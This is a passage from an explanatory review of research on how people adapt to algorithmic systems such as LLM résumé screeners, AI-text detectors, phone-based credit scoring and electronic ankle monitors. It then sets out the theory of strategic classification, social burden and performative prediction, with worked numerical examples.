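It seems to matter less whether an applicant uses the same model as the employer. GPT-4o and LLaMA showed no consistent preference for their own text over that of other models, but DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own text, strongly over LLaMA's and more weakly over GPT-4o's. If that pattern holds among current models, which are several generations newer, an applicant gets most of the advantage by using any popular model.

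Xu and colleagues used simulated shortlists to measure an incentive, but they did not observe whether applicants responded to it. Applicants also have reasons to use AI that are unrelated to AI screening. The paper cites earlier research in which algorithmic writing assistance improved applicants' writing and their chances of being hired. The spread of AI-written résumés therefore does not show how many applicants felt forced to use AI.

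Employers can reduce the bias with simple changes. Xu and colleagues tried instructing the model to ignore where a résumé came from, and combining its votes with those of smaller models that are worse at recognizing their own writing. These measures cut the model's preference for its own text over human text by 17 to 63%. But applicants cannot see whether an employer has taken either step, so they have the same reason to use the tool as before.

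### Writing that a detector mistakes for AI

Many teachers use detectors that are supposed to tell human writing from AI writing, and honest students want the detectors to recognize their work as human.

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of these detectors, reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, through seven detectors. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders.

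This is probably because detectors of this kind look for predictable text. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing is predictable. People writing in their second language have a smaller vocabulary and use common phrases more often, which makes their writing predictable too.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to rewrite the TOEFL essays with richer word choices, so that they sounded more like a native speaker's. The share that the detectors labeled as AI-generated fell from 61% to about 12%. A student who uses AI this way to keep honest work from being flagged may be breaking the rule that the detector is meant to enforce.

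These were detectors from early 2023, and newer ones may treat non-native writers better. The evidence of how students respond to detectors is mostly anecdotal. Callie Holtermann reported in *The New York Times* in 2025 that honest students had begun recording their screens as they wrote, in case someone accused them of using AI. The recordings make their work legible to teachers but don't change the prose or the detector's score. It is much harder to find out how many students have instead changed their style, by adding odd words or leaving in mistakes, because those who succeed have no reason to mention it.

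### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Unlike the studies above, an experiment in Nairobi measured both what people changed and whether the change helped them. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) modeled the experiment on apps that score how people use their phones to decide whether to lend them money. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Borrowers know that their behavior affects lending decisions. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, wanting a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for keeping savings in a mobile money account.

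The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in public places and installed an app that recorded calls, texts and other activity, but not their content. Financial rules barred the researchers from lending, so they paid rewards instead. In some weeks the app offered money for a single behavior, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Comparing those weeks with unpaid ones showed how easily people could change each behavior.

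The estimates in the revised version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), imply that a reward of one cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, make about two more calls or receive about one more call. The figure for texts is imprecise, but the pattern makes sense, since sending a text is easy and receiving a call depends on someone else. Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Those at the 90th percentile could do so twice as easily as those at the 10th, while people who called themselves skilled with technology had only a 9% advantage.

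Later, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that they were, for instance, high earners. Some participants saw only this offer. Others also saw the scoring rule and a calculator that showed what each action would earn. The rule for high earners paid about 0.6 cents for each call made and deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent.

Participants who saw only the offer made about five fewer calls than usual and sent about 12 more texts, and both changes reduced their reward. Participants who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. Based on these averages, and including a small reward for texts received, the first group lost about 7 cents through its changes and the second gained about 15. The averages for this one rule are too noisy to be strong evidence, but the pattern was similar when the researchers combined all the rules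 they had tried. Across those rules, 39% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people had to guess the rule, compared with 75% when they could see it.

Most of this was gaming in the sense used earlier, because the app paid people of any income to look rich. But a high earner whom the app had misjudged would have had to make the same changes, and would have had the same trouble guessing which ones. The participants had also agreed to install the app and earned money for it, whereas people who need a loan may have little choice.

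When Björkegren and colleagues showed people a standard scoring rule, its errors were 23% larger than when they kept it secret. They also designed rules to account for how people would respond, mainly by relying less on behaviors that are easy to change. When they disclosed these rules, the errors were only 9% larger than those of the secret standard rule.

### Adjusting to a monitor that cannot come off

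Unlike the participants in Nairobi, who could ignore a week's offer, people under electronic monitoring cannot ignore the system that tracks them. For *Living Inside the Black Box* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 24 people in China whose sentences required them to wear a tracking device, usually on the ankle. All had been monitored for at least three months. The devices reported their location, check-ins and battery level, and a bad record could lead to lost points, a warning or a formal review.

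Wearers knew the official rules but not how the system would treat borderline cases, such as a check-in three minutes late. GPS positions also drift, so a device can appear to move when its wearer has not. The system recorded one man as having left the permitted area while he was walking around outside his front door, and nobody had warned him that this could happen.

So some wearers ran their own tests. One man stood still at the edge of his permitted zone and watched how far the dot on his phone wandered. Another arrived a few minutes early for a minor check-in, then a few minutes late, and lost no points. A woman charged her device fully and spent a day waiting for it to run down. Wearers also compared notes when they met at check-ins, and one said he learned more from this than from the officials. One man was too afraid of a heavier penalty to test anything.

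A few of them used what they learned to gain some freedom. One driver mapped where he could go, set his phone to vibrate when he neared the boundary, and otherwise lived normally. But 20 of the 24 restricted themselves more than the rules required in at least some respects. They came home well before the curfew or avoided streets they were allowed to use. One construction worker walked an extra ten minutes to avoid a permitted street close to the boundary, in case the signal drifted.

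Some people kept these habits after the device came off. Nearly three months later, one woman still worked out where she could go and when she had to be back. A man said he had become more hesitant about everything.

The study's 24 interviews cannot show how common these behaviors are, and the researchers had no device logs to check the accounts against. They found their first participants through the judicial offices that supervise them, which gave people a reason to describe their tests as attempts to obey rather than to find loopholes. The researchers also did not interview the staff who ran the system, so it is unclear how much was decided by software and how much by a supervisor. This made little difference to wearers, who could not see how a location became a violation either way.

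Meng and colleagues think the problem is partly missing documentation. The manufacturer could state how accurate the location is and how long the battery lasts, as makers of ordinary fitness trackers do.

### What people knew, whether it worked and what it cost

The cases differ a good deal on all three points.

| Setting | Did people know what the system wanted? | Did adapting work? | What did it cost beyond time? |
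|---|---|---|---|
| Voice technology | Partly, from failed attempts | Some said so, but nobody measured it | Frustration, anger, a sense of giving up one's own way of speaking |
| AI assessment | They believed it wanted analytical people | Unknown | A less accurate account of themselves |
| Résumé screening | Seldom | In simulations, if they used the employer's model | Their own wording |
| AI-text detectors | Seldom | In a test, if ChatGPT did the rewriting | Their own style, and possibly a breach of the rules |
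| Phone scoring in Kenya | Only if the researchers told them | Mostly only then | Little, as the experiment paid them |
| Compulsory monitoring | They knew the rules but not the tolerances | Partly, after testing | Freedom of movement, constant attention, lasting caution |

People seem to have learned faster when the system responded sooner. Someone dictating a message sees the wrong word at once and can try again, and the man at the boundary could watch the dot move. A job applicant may wait weeks for a rejection that gives no reason, and cannot resend the same application with one thing changed. This may be why applicants rely on a stereotype of AI, while the people wearing monitors, who had far more to fear from a mistake, learned check-in times and battery life fairly precisely.

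Pedestrians are worse off than either group. They could only test a car's brakes by stepping in front of it.

The costs beyond time also fall in different places. A speaker who flattens an accent for a phone menu can drop the act when the call ends, and nobody judges her by it. In hiring, the altered self-description is what the employer uses to decide. An intuitive applicant who presents herself as analytical may lose a job that would have suited her, or get one that doesn't. (Studies of strategic classification usually count only the effort or money needed to change a feature, and would miss this.)

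Telling people what the system responds to would remove much of the guesswork, but the drawbacks depend on the setting. A phone line can tell callers to pause before giving their surname without harm. A lender that publishes its scoring rule also helps people it should turn down get approved, and in Nairobi even the rules designed for disclosure lost some accuracy. Electronic monitoring falls in between, because telling wearers how long a battery lasts helps them comply, but telling them exactly how far they can stray before anyone calls would help some of them stray that far.

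## What does adapting cost, and who pays the most?

When an institution raises its threshold because unqualified people adapt, qualified people have to do more too. Strategic classification offers a way to calculate this added burden and which qualified people bear the most of it. The results are largely theoretical and fit loan and job applicants better than pedestrians, but they explain where the burden comes from.

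### The institution moves first

The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. It opens with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school starts admitting children by the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads, and the number no longer predicts much about how a child will do.

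The model has two moves. An institution, which here means a deployer that also builds its own classifier, publishes a rule *f* that accepts or refuses people based on their features. A person with features *x* then looks at the rule and switches to whatever features *x′* maximize

*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f*(*x′*) is 1 if the rule accepts someone with those features and 0 if it refuses them, and *c*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost of changing *x* into *x′*. The features that the person ends up with are their *best response*. Someone whom the rule already accepts changes nothing. Anyone else looks for the cheapest change that would get them accepted, and makes it if it costs less than acceptance is worth, which is 1. (Hardt and colleagues count a refusal as −1, so people in their version will pay up to 2. The logic is the same.)

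The institution anticipates all this when it chooses *f*. It wants the rule to be right about people as they were before they changed anything, because in this model every change is cosmetic. The books in the attic don't make the child a better student. Hardt and colleagues call keeping the rule secret "not a robust solution", since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from who gets accepted.

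In this version, the institution's only goal is to make as many correct decisions as possible, and what honest people spend to get a correct decision doesn't count. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) added that cost to the model.

### Three loan applicants

Suppose a lender uses an applicant's features to estimate the likelihood *l* that they would repay. It accepts everyone whose likelihood reaches a threshold *t*. An applicant below the threshold can reach it at a cost of 4(*t* − *l*). Since a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, applicants will raise *l* by at most 0.25.

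If nobody could adapt, the lender would set the threshold *t* at 0.5, because everyone above that is more likely than not to repay. But people do adapt, so a threshold of 0.5 lets in everyone who started at 0.25 or higher. To accept only those who started at 0.5 or higher, the lender has to raise the threshold to 0.75, the highest score someone starting at 0.5 can reach.

The table shows what this does to three applicants who are all in fact qualified.

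| Applicant's likelihood | Cost when *t* = 0.5 | Cost when *t* = 0.75 | Cost when *t* = 0.75 and changes cost 1.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The social burden, shown in the bottom row, rises from 0 to 0.4, so the average qualified applicant now gives up two-fifths of the loan's value to get it. The lender accepts exactly the people it would have accepted if nobody could adapt, so the applicant at 0.55 has spent 0.8 to get the same decision.

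The last column describes applicants from a group for whom every change costs 50% more. Their burden is 0.6, and the social gap between the groups is 0.2. For the applicant at 0.55, qualifying would cost 1.2 and approval is worth only 1, so she doesn't adapt, and the lender wrongly refuses her.

Her cost of 1.2 still counts toward the burden even though she never incurs it. Milli and colleagues count the minimum cost a qualified person would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not that person adapts, because they doubt that real people respond optimally and wanted a measure that doesn't depend on their doing so.

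### Why a more accurate rule costs qualified people more

Milli and colleagues proved that this does not depend on the numbers in the example. They assume that looking more qualified costs something, that a bigger improvement costs more, and that looking less qualified is free. For example, it is easier to go bankrupt than to pay back a loan.

1. People who adapt choose the cheapest features that the rule accepts. Under these assumptions, those are the accepted features with the lowest likelihood, so even a complicated rule works like a threshold on the likelihood.
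2. If nobody adapts, the most accurate threshold is 0.5. Once people adapt, that threshold still admits everyone above 0.5, plus some people below it.
3. Lowering the threshold would only admit more people who are probably unqualified. If another threshold is more accurate than 0.5, it must be higher.
4. A higher threshold makes acceptance cheaper for nobody. It also changes the accuracy only if it shuts some people out, and since some of those people are qualified, the average cost for qualified people goes up.

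So every gain in accuracy over the 0.5 threshold raises the social burden, but the proof doesn't show by how much. Suppose that applicants' likelihoods are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that costs are 4(*t* − *l*) as before.

| Threshold | Lowest likelihood that gets in | Accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 68.8% | 0.17 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 73.4% | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 75.0% | 0.56 |
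| 0.875 | 0.625 | 73.4% | 0.89 |

(The burden starts above zero here because some people who would repay look unlikely to on paper.)

Going halfway, to 0.625, gives the lender three-quarters of the available gain in accuracy for two-fifths of the added burden. Going the rest of the way, to 0.75, adds 1.6 percentage points of accuracy and the other three-fifths of the burden. Going beyond 0.75 makes the lender less accurate and its applicants worse off, so the lender has no reason to do it.

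Milli and colleagues think institutions should often choose a point between the two extremes. In one of their examples, a university requires a standardized test. If the test costs applicants hundreds of dollars and barely improves admissions, the university may do better to drop it and accept slightly more mistakes.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that how hard it is to adapt depends only on how qualified a person looks, not on whether they are qualified. Résumé keywords fit this assumption, since anyone can type them. A supervised programming test doesn't fit it, because someone who knows the language but left it off her résumé needs an hour to prove it, while someone who has never used it needs months. An employer that relied on such a test could become stricter with people who don't know the language without adding much work for those who do.

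The rules designed for disclosure in Nairobi relied on features that are hard to change. That isn't enough, because people the system has misjudged will also find those features hard to change.

Some changes are more than cosmetic. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of paying off debt, which improves a credit score and also makes the borrower more creditworthy. In such cases some of the effort is useful in itself, whereas a caller who flattens an accent for a telephone menu gains no similar benefit.

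### Lower scores or higher costs

Adapting can burden a group more heavily because its qualified members look less qualified than they are. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical mistakes in a job application. Mistakes may be a sign of carelessness in native speakers, but careful non-native speakers make them too. A system that treats mistakes as evidence of carelessness will therefore score careful non-native speakers lower than equally careful native speakers.

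Suppose the three loan applicants had counterparts in another group who are just as qualified but score 0.1 lower, at 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the counterparts' burden is 0.07 and the original applicants' is 0. Raising the threshold to 0.75 increases these burdens to 0.73 and 0.4. The social gap grows from 0.07 to 0.33, even though the lender applies the same rule to everyone and everyone faces the same costs.

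A group can also carry a larger burden because changes cost its members more, as in the last column of the applicants' table. If every change costs *κ* times as much for group B as for group A, and their qualified members start from the same scores, then

social gap = (*κ* − 1) × burden of group A

With *κ* = 1.5 and a burden of 0.4 for group A, the gap is 0.2. The gap grows with the threshold because the burden does. If two groups differed by a factor of two, about as much as the most and least adaptable participants in Nairobi, the gap would equal group A's burden.

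Adapting is harder for some people than for others, for many reasons. Rich people who want to look influential can buy followers. Students from poor families often know less about how selective colleges choose. Milli and colleagues also cite research on universities that gave new parents of either sex an extra year to earn tenure, a permanent post. Afterward, the gap between men's and women's tenure rates widened. The suggested reason is that women did more of the childcare, so men got more research done during the extra year.

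A lender that has to use one threshold for two groups with different costs will also make different mistakes about each group. In the example, a compromise threshold of 0.70 admits members of the low-cost group if their likelihood of repaying is at least 0.45, but members of the high-cost group only if theirs is at least 0.53. Everyone the lender accepts who probably won't repay is in the low-cost group, and everyone it refuses who probably would repay is in the high-cost group. Podimata reports that Lily Hu and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2019. They also found that subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can leave everyone worse off.

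An average cost is a poor way to describe people who cannot adapt at all. A caller who stutters, for example, may be unable to make the required change. Counting his cost as infinite makes the average infinite, and leaving him out makes the average too low. It would make more sense to report separately the share of qualified people who can't adapt.

### What the credit scores can tell us

Milli and colleagues applied their theory to 301,536 American credit scores from a 2007 Federal Reserve report to Congress. The scale they used runs from 0 to 100, and lenders typically required a score of about 58 for their best interest rates. A borrower counted as qualified if they did not default, meaning they never fell 90 days behind on a debt during the following 18 to 24 months.

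Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Whatever minimum score a lender set, it excluded at least as large a share of these Black borrowers as of these white borrowers.

To calculate the social gap from this, the researchers assumed that raising a score by one point costs every borrower the same amount, *α*. Raising the threshold by a point then adds *α* to the cost for each reliable borrower below it and nothing for those above. If 40% of the reliable borrowers in one group and 20% in another were below the threshold, one more point would add 0.4*α* to the first group's burden and 0.2*α* to the second's. Each further point widens the gap in the same way, and by more when *α* is larger.

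When they then assumed that changes cost Black borrowers more, the gap grew even faster. That assumption is plausible because paying down debt is easier on a higher income, and Black Americans earn less on average.

The difference in scores was measured, but the gap in burden was calculated from assumptions about how hard it is to raise a score. Nobody asked borrowers what it takes to raise a score by a point, or observed how they responded when a lender raised its threshold. The study therefore makes a good case that stricter thresholds would burden reliable Black borrowers more, but it doesn't show how much more.

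### When people have to guess the rule

All of these calculations assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. But Podimata writes that people "seldom have full information about the decision-making rules used", and most non-users have almost none.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people have to infer a decision rule from other people's results. It finds that small errors in their guesses can lead to large errors in the institution's decisions, because people who adapt change only enough to reach what they think is the threshold.

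In the earlier example of evenly spread applicants and a threshold of 0.75, suppose everyone believes the threshold is 0.74. Applicants who started between 0.49 and 0.74 make the effort to reach 0.74, and the lender refuses them all. It also refuses those between 0.74 and 0.75, who thought they were safe. A quarter of all applicants, each of whom would probably repay, lose the loan because of an error of 0.01. If everyone had instead believed the threshold was 0.76, they would have made slightly more effort, and only those between 0.50 and 0.51 would have given up.

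Guessing too low is therefore much worse than guessing too high, so a sensible person has a reason to overshoot. In the example, aiming 0.05 above the threshold costs an extra 0.2, a fifth of the value of the loan. The people in China who wore tracking devices kept similar margins. The social burden leaves out these margins because it counts only the minimum cost. People who have to guess will usually do more than the minimum to get in, and some will make the effort and still fail.

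Ghalme and colleagues ran a simulation using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where individuals lend to each other. The simulated applicants saw a limited number of other people's applications and results, inferred the lender's rule from them and adapted accordingly. The lender used a rule designed for applicants who know it. When applicants had seen only a few examples, the lender's error rate was about nine percentage points higher than it would have been if it had published the rule. With 4,096 examples each, more than any real applicant would see, it was still about four points higher.

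The applicants did worse than the lender. With few examples, the lender refused about half of the creditworthy people it would have accepted if they had known the rule.

Prosper also had a social network, so the researchers could simulate what particular users would have learned from their contacts. One woman's real record was good enough for a loan. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and lost the loan. Another user could have reached the threshold with reasonable effort, but had few contacts and wrongly concluded that it would take too much. The users' records and friendships were real, but their adaptations were simulated, and "creditworthy" meant that Prosper had given them a good risk score, not that they had repaid a loan.

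This is consistent with the Nairobi experiment, in which an ordinary scoring rule made larger errors once it was published. The simulated lender used a rule designed to hold up even when people know it, and then kept it secret from them.

An institution can also lose accuracy by defending itself against gaming that isn't happening. If none of the evenly spread applicants know the rule, and so none adapt, a threshold of 0.75 gives the right decision 68.8% of the time, which is no better than a threshold of 0.5 when everybody adapts. Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution that is unsure could start at the lower threshold and raise it gradually as people learn how the system works.

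It is hard to say how much any of this matters in practice. In her 2025 survey, Podimata wrote that the field still had to identify a concrete application in which people could use its methods and compare them with alternatives.

### In detection, there is nobody to keep out

The conflict between accuracy and burden exists because unqualified people adapt too, and in pedestrian detection there are none.

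Suppose a car's software misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians and brakes needlessly for five shadows. If those 20 people find clothes that the software recognizes, it misses nobody and still brakes for five shadows, so adaptation has made it more accurate at the same threshold. The second step of the four-step proof fails here because adaptation causes no new false detections for a higher threshold to correct.

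The same goes for speech recognition. An honest student may see AI-text detectors as similar, but a student who cheated can rewrite an essay with the same tools, so a school that relies on a detector does face the conflict.

People still have to pay for being recognized in detection, but this cost comes from the quality of the software and from how much needless braking the manufacturer will tolerate. A bank can tell an honest applicant that its extra demands keep dishonest ones out. A car manufacturer has no such justification for asking more of pedestrians, and a better detector would reduce both missed people and needless braking. (Retraining on people who have adapted may still raise the bar, for a different reason.)

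The two forms of disadvantage apply fairly directly to detection. The Black speakers whose words commercial systems mistranscribed in 2020 started further from being understood, like the qualified borrowers with lower scores. For a wheelchair user who can only move backward, changing is harder and may be impossible.

### Training that counts the burden

Where the conflict is real, developers can include the burden in training. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* describes how. While training the classifier, the developer simulates each person's best response to it and looks for the classifier that minimizes

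errors after people adapt + *λ* × total minimum cost to qualified people

The weight *λ* sets how much the burden matters. At zero, the developer considers only accuracy. On data about credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted, a small *λ* reduced the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy, while larger values did lower accuracy. One possible reason, illustrated by the invented lender's table, is that accuracy hardly changes near its peak while the burden keeps rising. Another is that a classifier with many features can often reach nearly the same accuracy in several ways, some of which place a much smaller burden on the people being classified.

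Ignoring adaptation is a poor alternative. In another of the paper's tests, on data about spammers, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once the simulated users adapted. Anticipating their responses restored it to about 80%.

The developer has to know what changes cost people, though, and a wrong estimate can greatly reduce accuracy. In an artificial test where the true costs were a quarter of the assumed ones, accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to 74%. Training the classifier to cope with a range of possible costs brought it back to 91%. All these experiments simulated people who respond in the best way available to them, so they don't show how well the method would work on people who guess.

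Even when the average burden falls, one group can still bear a much larger burden than another. Vijay Keswani and Elisa Celis proposed in 2023 that developers maximize accuracy while keeping the social gap below a fixed limit, according to *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024), by Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian. In the example with three applicants, limiting the gap to 0.1 requires lowering the shared threshold from 0.75 to 0.675. The lender then accepts members of the low-cost group whose likelihood is at least 0.425, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

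The lender could avoid that loss by setting a separate threshold of about 0.67 for the high-cost group. Applicants in both groups who start at 0.5 or above could then qualify, and the high-cost applicant at 0.55 would get her loan at a cost of 0.7. But the lender would need to know which group each applicant belongs to and what changes cost that group, and American law bars lenders from setting different standards by race. A limit on the gap also has a loophole, because a lender can meet it by raising the cost of qualifying for the group that was better off.

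Diana and colleagues instead minimize the error rate of whichever group has the highest one, and they let the cost of adapting differ between groups. This could help the high-cost applicant whom the lender wrongly refused. The approach gives up some overall accuracy. Because it measures only errors, one group could still bear far higher costs than another for equally accurate decisions.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) shows that a fixed threshold can treat nearly identical people very differently. With a threshold of 0.75, an applicant at 0.501 spends almost the full value of the loan to reach the threshold and gets the loan, while one at 0.499 gives up and gets nothing. Zuo and Khalili prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed threshold creates a jump like this somewhere. They propose drawing the threshold at random from a range, so that people's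 chances and expected costs change gradually with their features.

The loss of accuracy from this method varies a lot. Zuo and Khalili measured accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both wrongful acceptances and missed qualified people. On simulated applicants based on credit-score data, the strictest version of their method lowered the score only from 0.986 to 0.975. On the records of 18,692 law students, it fell from 0.680 to 0.545. The method also makes decisions partly random, and Podimata notes that randomized rules can face legal problems. It limits the differences between similar people but doesn't aim to lower their average burden. It makes little sense for detection, because a car's braking threshold shouldn't be random.

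In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) point out that today's rule can change what adapting costs tomorrow. When American colleges stopped requiring admission tests, demand for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A college can't know exactly how such costs will change, so the paper models it as choosing this year's rule while preparing for the worst case among the costs that rule might produce next year.

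The researchers simulated two years of admissions, with 100 applicants a year and realistic test scores and activities. Compared with a rule that ignored the effect on future costs, their rule cut wrong decisions from about 50 to 34. The number of unqualified applicants who adapted fell from 41 to 16, but the number of qualified ones who did rose from 11 to 24, nearly all of them in the first year.

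The improvement came mostly in the second year, when the rule had made adapting so hard that hardly anyone tried. Alhanouti and colleagues count how many people adapt but don't measure the social burden, which is how hard adapting would be for qualified people. The method protects the college from gaming by making changes harder, including those that a qualified applicant with a misleadingly low score would need to make.

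## What happens when a system is retrained on people who have adapted?

When a developer retrains a system on people who have adapted to it, the new model can look best only because they keep adapting. Research on strategic classification mostly leaves this out because it assumes the institution foresees how everyone will respond, whereas developers often deploy a model and retrain it later.

Researchers study this loop under the name *performative prediction*. A prediction is performative if it changes the thing it predicts, as when a forecast of light traffic on a road draws more drivers to it. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing economic forecasts would make them wrong because people act on them. In 1954, however, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately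 Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after publication.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper with the same main title, developed a version for machine learning. They write *θ* for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases that appears once that model is in use. For a telephone system, *D*(*θ*) includes how callers speak to that particular version of the software. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the cases it brings about:

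PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) over cases *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on one case. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases.

Retraining ignores the second role. The developer takes the data that the current model *θ*ₜ produced, treats them as fixed, and chooses the next model to fit them:

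*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimizes the average of *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) over *D*(*θ*ₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on people who have adapted to it returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has lower performative risk. Strategic classification is a special case in which *D*(*θ*) is the population after everyone's best response. The optimal model is then the rule an institution would choose if it foresaw those responses.

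### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show how the two can differ with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature *X*, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + *θX*, and the true chance is

1/2 + *μX* + *εθX*

The number *μ* is the effect of the feature itself, and *ε* is how strongly the prediction influences the coin. Suppose both are 0.2, and consider tosses with *X* = +1. (Those with −1 are the mirror image.)

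With no model in use, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so ordinary learning gives *θ* = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the chance of heads to 74%. Retraining on the new tosses gives *θ* = 0.24, the next round gives 0.248, and further rounds converge to *μ*/(1 − *ε*) = 0.25. The optimal *θ* is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), or about 0.33.

| Model | *θ* | Predicted chance of heads | True chance once deployed | Performative risk (squared error) |
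|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts exactly the chance of heads for the coin it produces. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points but still has the lowest error, because overstating it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

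Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two routes to a low risk. If *φ* is the model now in use and *θ* is its replacement, then

PR(*θ*) = risk of *θ* on *D*(*φ*) + (risk of *θ* on *D*(*θ*) − risk of *θ* on *D*(*φ*))

They call reducing the first term *learning*, which fits the model to people as they currently behave, and reducing the second *steering*, which moves people toward behavior on which the model does well.

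A developer who minimizes performative risk may therefore change people more than one who ignores the feedback. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) analyzes this for yes-or-no outcomes. When outcomes follow predictions, minimizing performative risk pushes the average outcome toward one extreme. In the paper's simplest case, a developer who ignores the feedback and starts at equilibrium causes no such shift, but predicts less accurately. When outcomes move against predictions, the developer who ignores the feedback causes the larger shift.

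Deliberate steering of this kind is hard to do well in practice. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it produces. To check whether it is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that other model would produce. If retraining converges, it converges to a stable model.

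### When does retraining settle down?

Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than 1/2 and 0 otherwise. No stable model exists in this case, and retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. Something similar could happen if a school gave extra help only to students with a low predicted chance of graduating, and the help always worked.

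They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if three conditions hold:

1. The data respond smoothly. If the parameters change by some amount, the distribution moves by at most *ε* times that amount. (The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far.)
2. The loss is smooth, so a small change in a case changes the direction of training by at most *β* times as much.
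3. The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward around its best point at a rate of at least *γ*, and *ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds leave less than 0.1% of the original distance. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of these requirements on the loss or on the strength of the response is not met. If the loss also can't change too abruptly from one case to another, every stable model lies close to every optimal one when *ε* is small.

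A simulation tested repeated retraining using the credit records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Borrowers could change three of ten features, namely the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. Retraining converged within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. The theory's limit on *ε*, which measures the strength of that response, seems cautious. A version of retraining that takes one small step per round also converged for small *ε*, although none of the settings met the stricter limit proved for that version.

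The experiment used real records but calculated borrowers' responses with a formula that shifts the three features by the same amount for every borrower, *ε* times the model's weights. It assumes that all borrowers understand the rule, find the change equally hard, and adapt. The experiment shows when a lender's model stops changing, but it shows little about how borrowers fare after that.

### What the risk leaves out

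Performative risk measures a system's errors after people have responded to it, but not the burden of responding. So when non-users adapt to be recognized correctly, the risk can fall even though the model hasn't changed.

Suppose that of every 100 callers to a telephone system, 80 speak in a way the software handles well and 20 have an accent it handles badly. The current software, model A, gets the surname wrong in 5% of calls from the first group and 40% from the second, for a total of 12 errors per 100 calls. Then 15 of the 20 learn to flatten their accents, which lowers their error rate to 5%, but the other five can't. Errors fall to 6.75 per 100 calls entirely because callers changed how they speak.

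Suppose the developer could replace A with model B, which gets 7% of surnames wrong in the first group and 10% in the second. With B, callers would gain so little from flattening their accents that nobody would bother.

| Errors per 100 calls | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| When nobody adapts | 12 | 7.6 |
| When 15 callers have adapted to A | 6.75 | 7.15 |

Each model does better than the other on the calls that it produces itself. If the developer starts with A and retrains, A wins by 6.75 to 7.15 and stays in place. Starting with B, B wins by 7.6 to 12. Both are stable in this two-way choice, so which one callers end up with depends on which came first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason, since nothing in the data challenges them. (A developer may also see the lower total and miss how badly A still treats the five.)

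The optimal model by performative risk is A, because 6.75 is less than 7.6. Adding a weighted cost term, as *Strategic Classification Made Practical* does in training, can reverse this:

total harm = errors + *λ* × number of calls in which someone adapted

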